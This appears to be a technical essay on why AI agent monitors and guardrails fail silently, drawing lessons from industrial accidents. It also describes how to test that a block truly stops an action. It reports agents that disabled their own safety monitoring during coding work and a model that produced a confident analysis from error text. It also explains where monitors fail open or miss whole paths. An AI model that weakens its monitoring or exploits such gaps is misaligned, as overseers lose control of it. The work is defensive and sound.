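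The crew had also switched off some protections. To avoid waking people, they routinely set certain gas detectors to "inhibited", so that a detection appeared on the control panel but no alarm sounded. Mike Williams, a technician on the rig, testified that managers had inhibited the general alarm for the same reason, as Claims Journal (2010) reported. The crew had bypassed another system, designed to keep gas away from sources of ignition by cutting electrical power if the ventilation's safety features failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the company's other rigs did the same.

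After the explosions, a supervisor tried to activate the emergency disconnect system, which should have sealed the well and released the rig from it. The control panel seemed to show that the system was working, but the supervisor concluded that the signal had never left the panel. The explosions may already have broken the connection. The panel showed only that someone had given the command, just as a monitor's log of a block shows only that the monitor ordered one. Meanwhile, the captain was asking another manager for permission to use the system because he didn't know he could authorize it himself.

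A last automatic system should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well at the blowout preventer, a large assembly of valves on the seabed. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), the explosion probably triggered this system, but it failed to seal the well. The manufacturer called for the blowout preventer to be recertified every three to five years, but the rig's owner had let more than ten years pass. This shows poor maintenance, but doesn't prove that an inspection would have found the fault.

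### Target, 2013: alerts that nobody followed up

The data theft at the US retailer Target involved no physical equipment, and is the closest of the four cases to an agent's monitor. Software detected the intruders' programs and alerted the security team, but the alerts led to no timely action. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives this sequence:

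- 12 November: the intruders first enter Target's network.
- 30 November: they install a program for sending stolen data out. FireEye, Target's detection software, issues urgent alerts. An antivirus program had detected suspicious behaviour on the same server about two days earlier.
- 2 December: the intruders install newer versions, which trigger more alerts, and data starts to leave the network.
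- 12 December: the US Department of Justice contacts Target about the theft.
- 15 December: Target removes most of the intruders' programs.

The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The committee's staff relied on press reports and outside analyses because Target had not finished its own forensic examination. The order of events is therefore less certain than for Tempe, where it comes from the car's records.

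Target had about two days between the first FireEye alerts and the first loss of data. FireEye could delete malware automatically, but the security team had turned that function off. Two experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) said that most FireEye customers did the same, because the function sometimes flagged harmless data and halted email and web traffic. Turning it off was defensible as long as somebody investigated the alerts.

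The alerts carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff suggest that the security team may have taken them for false positives if the system often raised alarms. This would be alarm fatigue, like the ignored drug alerts in hospitals, but the staff don't say how many alerts the team received. Another retailer, Neiman Marcus, had almost 60,000 alarms during a breach, and its employees dismissed them as false positives.

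### Four causes

The table groups the failures by cause. Most of the accidents appear in several rows.

| Cause | Tempe | Buncefield | Deepwater Horizon | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connection to an actuator | No hard braking if it could only soften a crash | "Stop" button never connected | Gas detectors not linked to engine shutdown | |
| Connection switched off | Volvo's emergency braking; one-second suppression of Uber's | | Inhibited alarms; bypassed power shutdown | Automatic deletion |
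| Untested connection | | "Stop" button; overfill switch not checked after its tests | Blowout preventer overdue for recertification | |
| Person who did not act | Operator looking at her phone | Managers and contractor who left the gauge unreliable | Bridge crew that left the engines running | Security team that didn't follow up the alerts |

In Tempe, on the Deepwater Horizon and at Target, the response depended on a person because somebody had left out or turned off an automatic one. They did so at least partly because of false alarms. Uber wanted to avoid needless emergency manoeuvres, the rig's crew didn't want false alarms to wake them, and FireEye's customers didn't want legitimate email blocked. A monitor that raises many false alarms can therefore lose its power to block anything, even if its detection rate stays high.

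All four causes have equivalents in agent software. A guardrail that only logs violations is not connected to anything that can stop the agent. If a developer turns off LiteLLM's `fail_on_error`, the connection is switched off during outages. A hook with a mistyped path is an untested connection, because running it once would expose the mistake. A user who approves every permission prompt without reading it is in the same position as the operator in Tempe.

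These accidents show that each kind of failure can happen and how several can combine. They can't show how often such connections fail, because investigators choose cases after something has gone wrong. If an automatic shutdown works in 999 emergencies out of 1,000, the one failure may lead to several official reports, while most of the successes leave no public record. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that number doesn't give a failure rate because nobody published how many of those trips involved an emergency.

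Alarms also look clearer in hindsight. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the Senate committee that the company was reviewing its judgements "with the benefit of hindsight and new information", according to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014). At Buncefield, a supervisor who treated the stuck gauge as a nuisance had been right every time until that night. Hindsight therefore makes it hard to say how a reasonable person would have responded to any of these alarms.

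Hindsight matters much less for the faulty connections. Someone could have found the unconnected "stop" button, the switch without a padlock, and the gas detectors with no link to the engines before any accident, without knowing which alarm would turn out to be real. The accident reports are therefore stronger evidence about connections than about the people who failed to respond.

### Silent failures in a working agent system

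Comparable records for AI agents are rare. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied 22 incidents over about eight weeks in one personal assistant system, which ran roughly 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner's messaging apps. Wu included only silent failures, during which every automated indicator still showed normal operation. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 checks of its rules and configuration, and nearly all of them kept passing during most of the incidents.

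A person reading the system's output found about 70 percent of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a daily summary looked shallow or that an expected analysis hadn't arrived. Wu left out any fault that a test caught promptly, since it wasn't silent. This guarantees a poor result for the tests, and it means the 70 percent doesn't apply to all faults in agent systems. The share is also a rough estimate, and may be high because the owner paid unusually close attention. Still, thousands of checks can pass while the system fails in ways that a reader notices.

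Some of the incidents closely resemble the industrial accidents. When the system's gateway was down for nine hours, three alarms failed to help. A filter for quiet hours suppressed both notification channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was running. The connection between alarm and response was switched off in the first case, missing in the second and untested in the third.

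In other incidents, checks that never ran were counted as passes. For months, one program looked for the instructions of 67 checks in the wrong field of a file, found none, ran no checks, and reported that all 67 had passed. In another incident, a summary counted checks that had found a violation but not checks that had crashed, so it reported that all rules held even though many of the checks were not working. This is the miscounting of unevaluated actions described earlier, in a system that someone used every day.

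The longest failure lasted 60 days and affected a backup to an external drive. The operating system denied access requests from both the backup program and the tools meant to diagnose the problem. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The stuck gauge at Buncefield misled staff in the same way, because the screen showed an ordinary reading while the gauge was measuring nothing.

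A language model can make such a failure even harder to notice. In one incident, a text-encoding fault put error messages where a model expected findings from the system's stored notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. An ordinary program might have displayed the error text or an empty page, and a reader would probably have questioned either one. The 22 incidents included four such or similar fabrications, counting one in which the text came from a faulty backup script instead.

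Wu also found that the system's audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. Such audits are therefore useful against known faults, but a developer can't conclude from a clean audit that there are no new kinds of fault.

The study covers one system, and its two operators, Wu and an AI assistant, classified the incidents themselves. The assistant also helped write the incident reports and the paper. Independent reviewers might have classified some incidents differently. Most of the incidents involve lost error messages rather than a monitor refusing an action, so they are better evidence about alarms that reach nobody than about blocks that fail. The study could not include any failure that was still undetected when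 it ended.

### Two agents that weakened monitoring at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents weakened internal safety monitoring during routine coding tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In both cases, the agent considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

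In both cases, the connection between the alarm and the response was switched off. People disabled the protections on the Deepwater Horizon and at Target, whereas at OpenAI an agent did so while doing its work.

OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet for the agents' behaviour and is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable. Two incidents can't show how common this is, particularly since OpenAI could report only the cases it had discovered. But they give a practical reason for Anderson's old requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof. An agent that works on a program needs permission to change the program's code, but it should not be able to change the monitor without someone else's approval.

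## Ways to test that a verdict reaches execution

Refineries and chemical plants look for broken connections before they cause harm, using a routine test that runs all the way to the valve. Developers can test an agent's monitor in much the same way.

### Proof tests in industry

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, calls a protection of this kind a safety instrumented function. It consists of a sensor that measures something such as the level in a tank, a logic unit that compares the measurement with a limit, and a final element, usually a valve, that stops the flow. For an agent, the corresponding parts are the description of the action that reaches the monitor, the monitor's verdict, and the orchestrator's refusal to run the tool.

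Such a function spends nearly all its time waiting. The valve may stay open for years while its stem slowly seizes, and nobody notices because the valve is supposed to be open. A proof test is a periodic test for hidden failures like this, and the standard requires it to cover the whole function, including the final element. The test has to move the valve, because a technician who simulated a full tank and only checked that the control room screen displayed "closing" would miss a seized valve. Closing the valve can halt production, so between full tests some plants move it only part of the way. This reveals a seized stem but not whether the valve leaks when closed.

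A short calculation shows the value of frequent tests. Suppose hidden failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per year, and a test every *T* years finds and repairs them all. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the function has failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), or about λ*t* when λ*t* is small. It rises from zero to about λ*T* just before the next test, so the chance that the function fails when the plant needs it is on average

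failure probability on demand ≈ λ*T*/2.

With 0.02 hidden failures a year, this gives 0.01 under yearly tests and about 0.0008 under monthly ones.

The formula covers only failures that the test can find. Suppose half of the hidden failures are in the valve, but the monthly test goes only as far as the screen, and the valve itself is tested only every ten years. The valve alone then contributes 0.01 × 10/2 = 0.05. Even if the function passes every monthly test, the total is about 60 times what it would be if the monthly test moved the valve.

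The formula also doesn't cover software design bugs, because they don't occur at random. If a monitor's adapter returns "false" to a framework that reacts only to errors, every block fails from installation onward. The first test of this case will find the bug, but repeating a test that omits the case won't, however often it runs. Safety engineers call these systematic failures and try to prevent them through requirements on design, review and change control.

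A working software connection can still break later, when a credential expires, a provider updates a server or someone installs Git for Windows. If such breaks happen twice a year at unpredictable times, the formula gives an estimate that blocking will be broken about 1.9 percent of the time with weekly tests and 0.3 percent with daily ones. This again counts only breaks that the test can detect. When developers know about a change, they can test right after it.

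### A harmless action that the system has to block

An equivalent test for the payments assistant needs an action that does no damage if the block fails, such as a transfer of one cent to a second account the office owns. Each attempt has its own reference number so that the tester can recognise it.

1. Set the verdict to "allow", send the transfer, and confirm that the cent arrives.
2. Set the verdict to "block" and send another transfer.
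3. Wait longer than the slowest payment takes, then check the receiving account.
4. Remove the forced verdict and confirm that the monitor's normal rules apply again.

The initial transfer is a positive control. Without it, a missing cent might mean only that the payment tool was broken or that the tester was looking at the wrong account. The last step is included because a test can disable a safeguard, as happened with the overfill switch at Buncefield.

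As with the dummy monitor mentioned earlier, forcing the verdict means that any failure must come from the software after it. The tester can also replay a saved tool call instead of waiting for the model to propose one, so that every attempt is identical. But the test must use the live system's tools, credentials and settings, because a test on a developer's laptop wouldn't reveal a mistyped path on the office server.

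To find out whether the block stopped the action, the tester has to check the receiving account or mailbox, not the monitor's log. Khan's test programs similarly recorded the actions themselves.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, show that a log may reveal little about a guardrail failure. They ran five multi-agent applications, injected ten kinds of fault, and asked five language models to diagnose the faults from records of the runs. In 25 runs, the fault made a guardrail pass a request it should have refused. Even with three guesses per run, no model identified this fault in more than one of the 25. The same models recognised an outright tool failure in at least 23 of 25. Adding the record of a normal run for comparison didn't help them identify the guardrail fault.

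Four of the five were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might do better. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a false "pass" looks just like a real approval to anyone who doesn't know the guardrail should have refused the request. The one-cent test avoids this problem because the tester knows the right answer in advance.

A successful test applies only to the tool and the kind of stop it used. If the assistant can make payments, send emails and run shell commands, each of these needs its own test with a harmless action. Each kind of stop also needs its own test, because in Khan's tests the same framework could pass with one kind and fail with another.

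### The same action with a failing monitor

The tester should then repeat the test while the monitor is unable to give a proper verdict. The four conditions below need separate tests because different code usually handles each one.

| Monitor's condition | How to produce it | Fault the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | End its process during a check | Software treats the lost connection as permission |
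| Slow | Delay its answer past the time limit | The action starts before the verdict, or a late "block" has no effect |
| Unreachable | Hold its network traffic without closing the connection | The orchestrator waits forever, or gives up and acts |
| Malformed output | Return an empty, cut-off or plain-text answer | Software reads an answer it can't parse as "allow" |

If the agent attempts a one-cent test transfer while the monitor is down, the cent should never arrive in a fail-closed system. In a fail-open system it should arrive, and the records should list the transfer as unevaluated. The tester should check the account again after the monitor recovers, because an orchestrator may have queued the transfer and may send it then.

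Passing a fault test also means little if the fault never took effect. In Xu's benchmark, which covers ten classes of fault, a missing receipt doesn't count as proof that one did. For the payments assistant, the tester would want a network record showing that the orchestrator sent the monitor a request and received no response. Without that record, the tester can't rule out that the monitor was working normally and blocked the transfer itself.

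Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends making each component that a check depends on fail, one at a time and in a contained environment, and then inspecting the lasting result. Two of Jarmak's own safeguards could fail to enforce their rules when components were missing. One was a queue that held certain actions for a person to approve, but scripts could run without waiting for the approval. The other was a hook that required an agent to reproduce a bug before changing any code, and it stopped enforcing this when one program was missing from the computer. Two cases from one engineer can't establish how common such faults are, but testing for them can take little effort. Deleting one program and trying to change a file would have exposed the second fault.

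The same approach works when the monitor is a person. Jarmak suggests testing an approval, a rejection, an edit, a cancellation and a timeout, and checking that a rejected action fails by every route. An edited action should need a new approval if the edit changes what the person authorised. If someone approves a payment of 50 dollars and the agent then changes it to 500, the old approval shouldn't count.

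### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each block fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one block in 100 failed, 300 trials would all succeed only 4.9 percent of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials. With few trials the limit is very loose, and by the exact calculation, the seven denials in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35 percent. If one of 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent, but the developer should find the cause, fix it, and start the count again rather than just report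 that figure.

The 1 percent limit applies only to the conditions the tester tried. Testing one tool with a working monitor and under each of the four failures takes 5 × 300 = 1,500 trials. At ten seconds each, that is a little over four hours of computer time for one tool and almost two days for ten.

Making the trials independent is harder. Software tends to do the same thing with the same input, so 300 identical transfers may provide no more evidence than one. The tester should vary what might matter, including the amount, the recipient, the timing of the fault and the number of tool calls in a reply. The limit then applies only to the mix of cases the tester drew from, so trials in dollars won't reveal a bug that affects only payments in yen.

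### Comparing a control's records with the operating system's

A test action can show that calls to one tool stop, but not which other actions the monitor never receives. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured this in *guardscope* by comparing a control's records with the kernel's. Programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs or connect to the network. If the kernel recorded an action and the control has no decision about it, the control didn't check it.

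The guardscope study identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Broadly, these are work inside the orchestrator's own program, programs it starts, network connections, calls to tool servers, tasks it delegates or schedules for later, and exchanges outside ordinary tool calls. The study also defined eight designs, ranging from no control, through gateways and the orchestrator's own permission checks, to enforcement in the kernel. The guardscope software first predicts from a control's source code which paths the control can check. It then runs a fixed set of 15 actions through a real orchestrator, using replayed tool calls instead of a model.

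Before each measured run, guardscope sends an action that the policy must deny. The run starts only if the control refuses this action and the refusal appears in its records. Without this test, a control that was still loading would seem to miss actions it normally checks.

One design combined the orchestrator's own permission checks with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. It checked all seven tool-server calls but none of the other eight actions, such as writing files and starting programs. A control in the kernel checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool-server calls. Between them, the two designs checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, though they don't report a run that combines these two.

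The 15 actions are a test set, so neither result means that a control covers 7/15, or 47 percent, of an agent's activity. A real agent might make a thousand tool-server calls for every program it starts. To estimate the coverage term in the earlier formula for violations let through, a developer would have to make the same comparison on the agent's normal work.

The agreement between prediction and measurement is encouraging but covers only four of the 15 paths. One gateway design also produced the same outcome counts with two orchestrators, which suggests that the counts depend more on where the control sits than on the orchestrator. The study contains little evidence about enforcement. To confirm each denial, guardscope checks that the kernel recorded no such action. This is the right test, but Toyoda and colleagues describe only two denied actions in the measured runs.

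The kernel's record also doesn't include the contents of messages. It can show that the assistant connected to the bank, but not whether the bank made a payment, so the tester still has to check the account.

### One rule at four interception points

A company may apply the same policy through a hook in its coding agent and a gateway in front of its office tools. Its staff will probably assume that the policy works the same way in both. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this assumption on Oathpost, a control system that Shaw built. An orchestrator can reach Oathpost's single decision service from a wrapper inside the agent's program, a gateway in front of a tool server, a network proxy or a hook.

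Shaw prepared 1,540 test requests and sent each one through every interception point that could carry it. Stand-in tools recorded whether the action had run. The software compared the decision, the result for each rule and the audit record with those from the wrapper, and found no differences in 1,865 comparisons.

In another five cases, the hook never sent the request to the decision service. Each request contained a whole number of at least 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or a negative number of similar size. The hook first measures a request's size with code that can't handle such numbers, and it treated the resulting error as a sign that the request was too big. A payments assistant could trigger this by accident if it sent a 17-digit invoice reference as a number. In a fail-closed session, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. In a fail-open session, which is Oathpost's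 default, it returned no verdict and only added one to a count of missing records. The coding agent's ordinary permission checks would then decide whether the call ran.

The policy and the decision service were both working correctly, so testing either one alone wouldn't have revealed the fault. The test cases that came with the system didn't reveal it either, because none contained a large enough number. Shaw found it by systematically generating 1,360 more cases from unusual values. This is a good reason to vary the test action, since 300 ordinary transfers would all have passed.

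Agreement also isn't evidence about requests that an interception point can't carry. The gateway couldn't carry 1,195 of the 1,540 requests, the hook 1,188 and the proxy 367. Shaw attributes most of the first two figures to the way the tests drove the software, not to the software itself. But the limitation can matter in use. If a request arrives without its network destination, Oathpost marks any rule about destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call. A company could therefore write a list of permitted addresses and get no protection from it at a gateway that doesn't pass on the address. To detect this, the tester needs to try one forbidden action for each rule at each interception point.

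Shaw also checked the tests by deliberately adding faults to the software and counting how many the tests detected. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of request and fault in which the fault could make a difference. In 217 of these, the software had dropped the request's arguments on the way to the decision service. The decision stayed the same in 97 of the 217, so only comparing the requests themselves revealed the loss. For example, if a gateway dropped the currency from every transfer, no decision would change until the company added a rule about currencies, and that rule would never work.

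The perfect score is limited evidence because the faults came from the test suite's own catalogue. When Shaw instead made 149 small changes to the source code at the interception points, the tests missed 73. Some of these changes don't affect behaviour, so 73 is an upper limit on the real misses. But the standard tests missed at least one change that mattered, the removal of the field that records on whose authority a call is made.

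### Complete records while parts of the system fail

A developer who wants to count unevaluated actions needs records that survive a failure. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this in Oathpost too. Oathpost's decision service saves each decision in a database before answering, and returns an error instead of a decision if the save fails. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, so anyone can detect a change to an old entry. The fingerprints don't reveal entries missing from the end, because the shortened chain is still consistent.

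Shaw therefore had the client programs keep their own list of the answers they received, and compared it with the database afterwards. Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, freezes, network failures and a full disk, with five runs for each and five more without a fault. In the 70 runs, the clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. Every decision they received was in the database exactly once.

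A positive control showed that the comparison could detect a loss. Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, and then crashed the database. Across five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received were missing, with at least one lost in each run. The chain of fingerprints still passed its check every time.

The loss rate is better measured per fault than per decision, because any loss would occur in the moments around a fault, and most of the 125,112 clean decisions came at other times. Five clean runs are compatible with a loss in up to 45 percent of faults of that kind. Shaw therefore rejects the calculation that divides three by the number of decisions, which would put the loss rate below 0.0024 percent. The study is much stronger evidence that the design works as intended than that losses are rare.

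The records were complete, but they did not reliably show what had happened outside the database. In 287 cases, the database contained a decision that the client never received. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second limit, when a fail-closed client would already have refused the action. An auditor who counted recorded permissions as completed payments would include some payments that never took place.

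In a further 20 runs, Shaw used the real client library and logged whether a test tool ran. Some runs had no fault, and in the others the database, the decision service or a cache crashed. Of the 17,810 calls, 9,163 were under a fail-closed policy. The library refused 364 of these, and none ran without a recorded permission. This is direct evidence that failing closed worked in one system under three kinds of fault. However, the policy would have allowed every fail-closed call, so the runs tested what happens when permission is missing, but not whether a "block" verdict holds during a fault.

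The study also shows why a frozen component needs a separate test from a crashed one. Oathpost relied on time limits inside the database to cut off slow requests. When the whole database froze, it could not enforce those limits, so requests already in progress waited. A separate cap on the number of requests in progress kept the rest of the service responsive.

Saving every decision first took about 45 percent of the service's time per decision at a light load. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second before more than one answer in 100 took over half a second. That is enough for almost 300 agents that each act every five seconds. The limit falls quickly if the database is far away. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange with the database, the service delivered only about one decision per second. All these measurements come from one laptop, so the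 effect of distance is more informative than the exact rates.

### What Proof-of-Guardrail can certify

The methods above require access to the system. Customers using someone else's agent usually lack that access and have to trust the operator's claim that a guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to replace that claim with a signed statement.

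The operator puts the agent inside a wrapper program that passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through a publicly known guardrail. The wrapper runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded. With each response, the customer receives a signed statement containing one fingerprint of the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings, and another of the request and response. The customer compares the first with the published code and the second with the messages, while the agent itself can stay secret.

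If the fingerprints match, the customer knows this response came from an agent running inside this wrapper. As long as the hardware and its signing keys are sound, an operator can't advertise one guardrail and secretly run a weaker one. None of the other methods gives an outsider this assurance.

The statement doesn't certify that the guardrail judged correctly, since a guardrail that misses half of all violations gets an equally valid signature. It also doesn't by itself show how the guardrail handles its own errors. If the published code allows an action whenever the guardrail crashes, a crash doesn't change the code's fingerprint, so the customer would have to read the code to find out.

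The signature also doesn't prove what happened outside the wrapper. If the agent replies, "I did not make the payment," a valid signed statement proves that the wrapped agent produced that sentence, but not that the money is still in the account. The wrapper can also check tool calls, and the customer can confirm from the code that it does. Even then, the tool might have committed the payment before a cancellation reached it, or the agent's operator might run a second copy of the agent outside the wrapper.

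### Which step each method tests

The table arranges the methods by the steps between a proposal and its commit point.

| Method | Step it tests | Independent evidence | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring on recorded actions | Judgement | Labels on the actions | Whether any block takes effect |
| Kernel comparison (Toyoda and colleagues) | Interception | Operating system's records | Quality of the verdicts; effects on other computers |
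| One policy at four places (Shaw) | Interception, judgement and delivery | Copies of the requests; stand-in tools | Errors common to all four; requests that a place can't carry |
| Records under faults (Shaw) | Missing verdicts; record-keeping | Clients' own lists; log of the test tool | Whether a "block" holds during a fault |
| *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* | Identity of the guardrail in use | Hardware signature | Quality of the verdicts; outside effects |
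| Harmless action with a forced verdict | Delivery, orchestrator's response and commit point | Receiving account or mailbox | Judgement; untested tools and conditions |

None of these studies took a single system and measured all four rates in the formula for violations let through. A developer could do so by using the kernel comparison to measure coverage, the monitor's uptime on suspicious actions to measure availability, a labelled set of actions to measure detection, and harmless test actions to measure enforcement.

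Some rules don't suit a test with a forbidden action. Koch and Wellbrock propose asking whether software can observe the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, and whether the agent could still do its job if the action were stopped early enough. The daily transfer cap meets all three. A rule that the assistant must treat suppliers fairly fails the second, because people will disagree about what is fair. For such a rule, they would rely on human judgement and good records for later review.

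If a developer has time for only one of these tests, the harmless action is the best choice for an irreversible tool. It is the only method in the table designed to follow a block through to the real account, and it needs no special software. If the test fails, it doesn't show which step is at fault, but the other methods can help find it.
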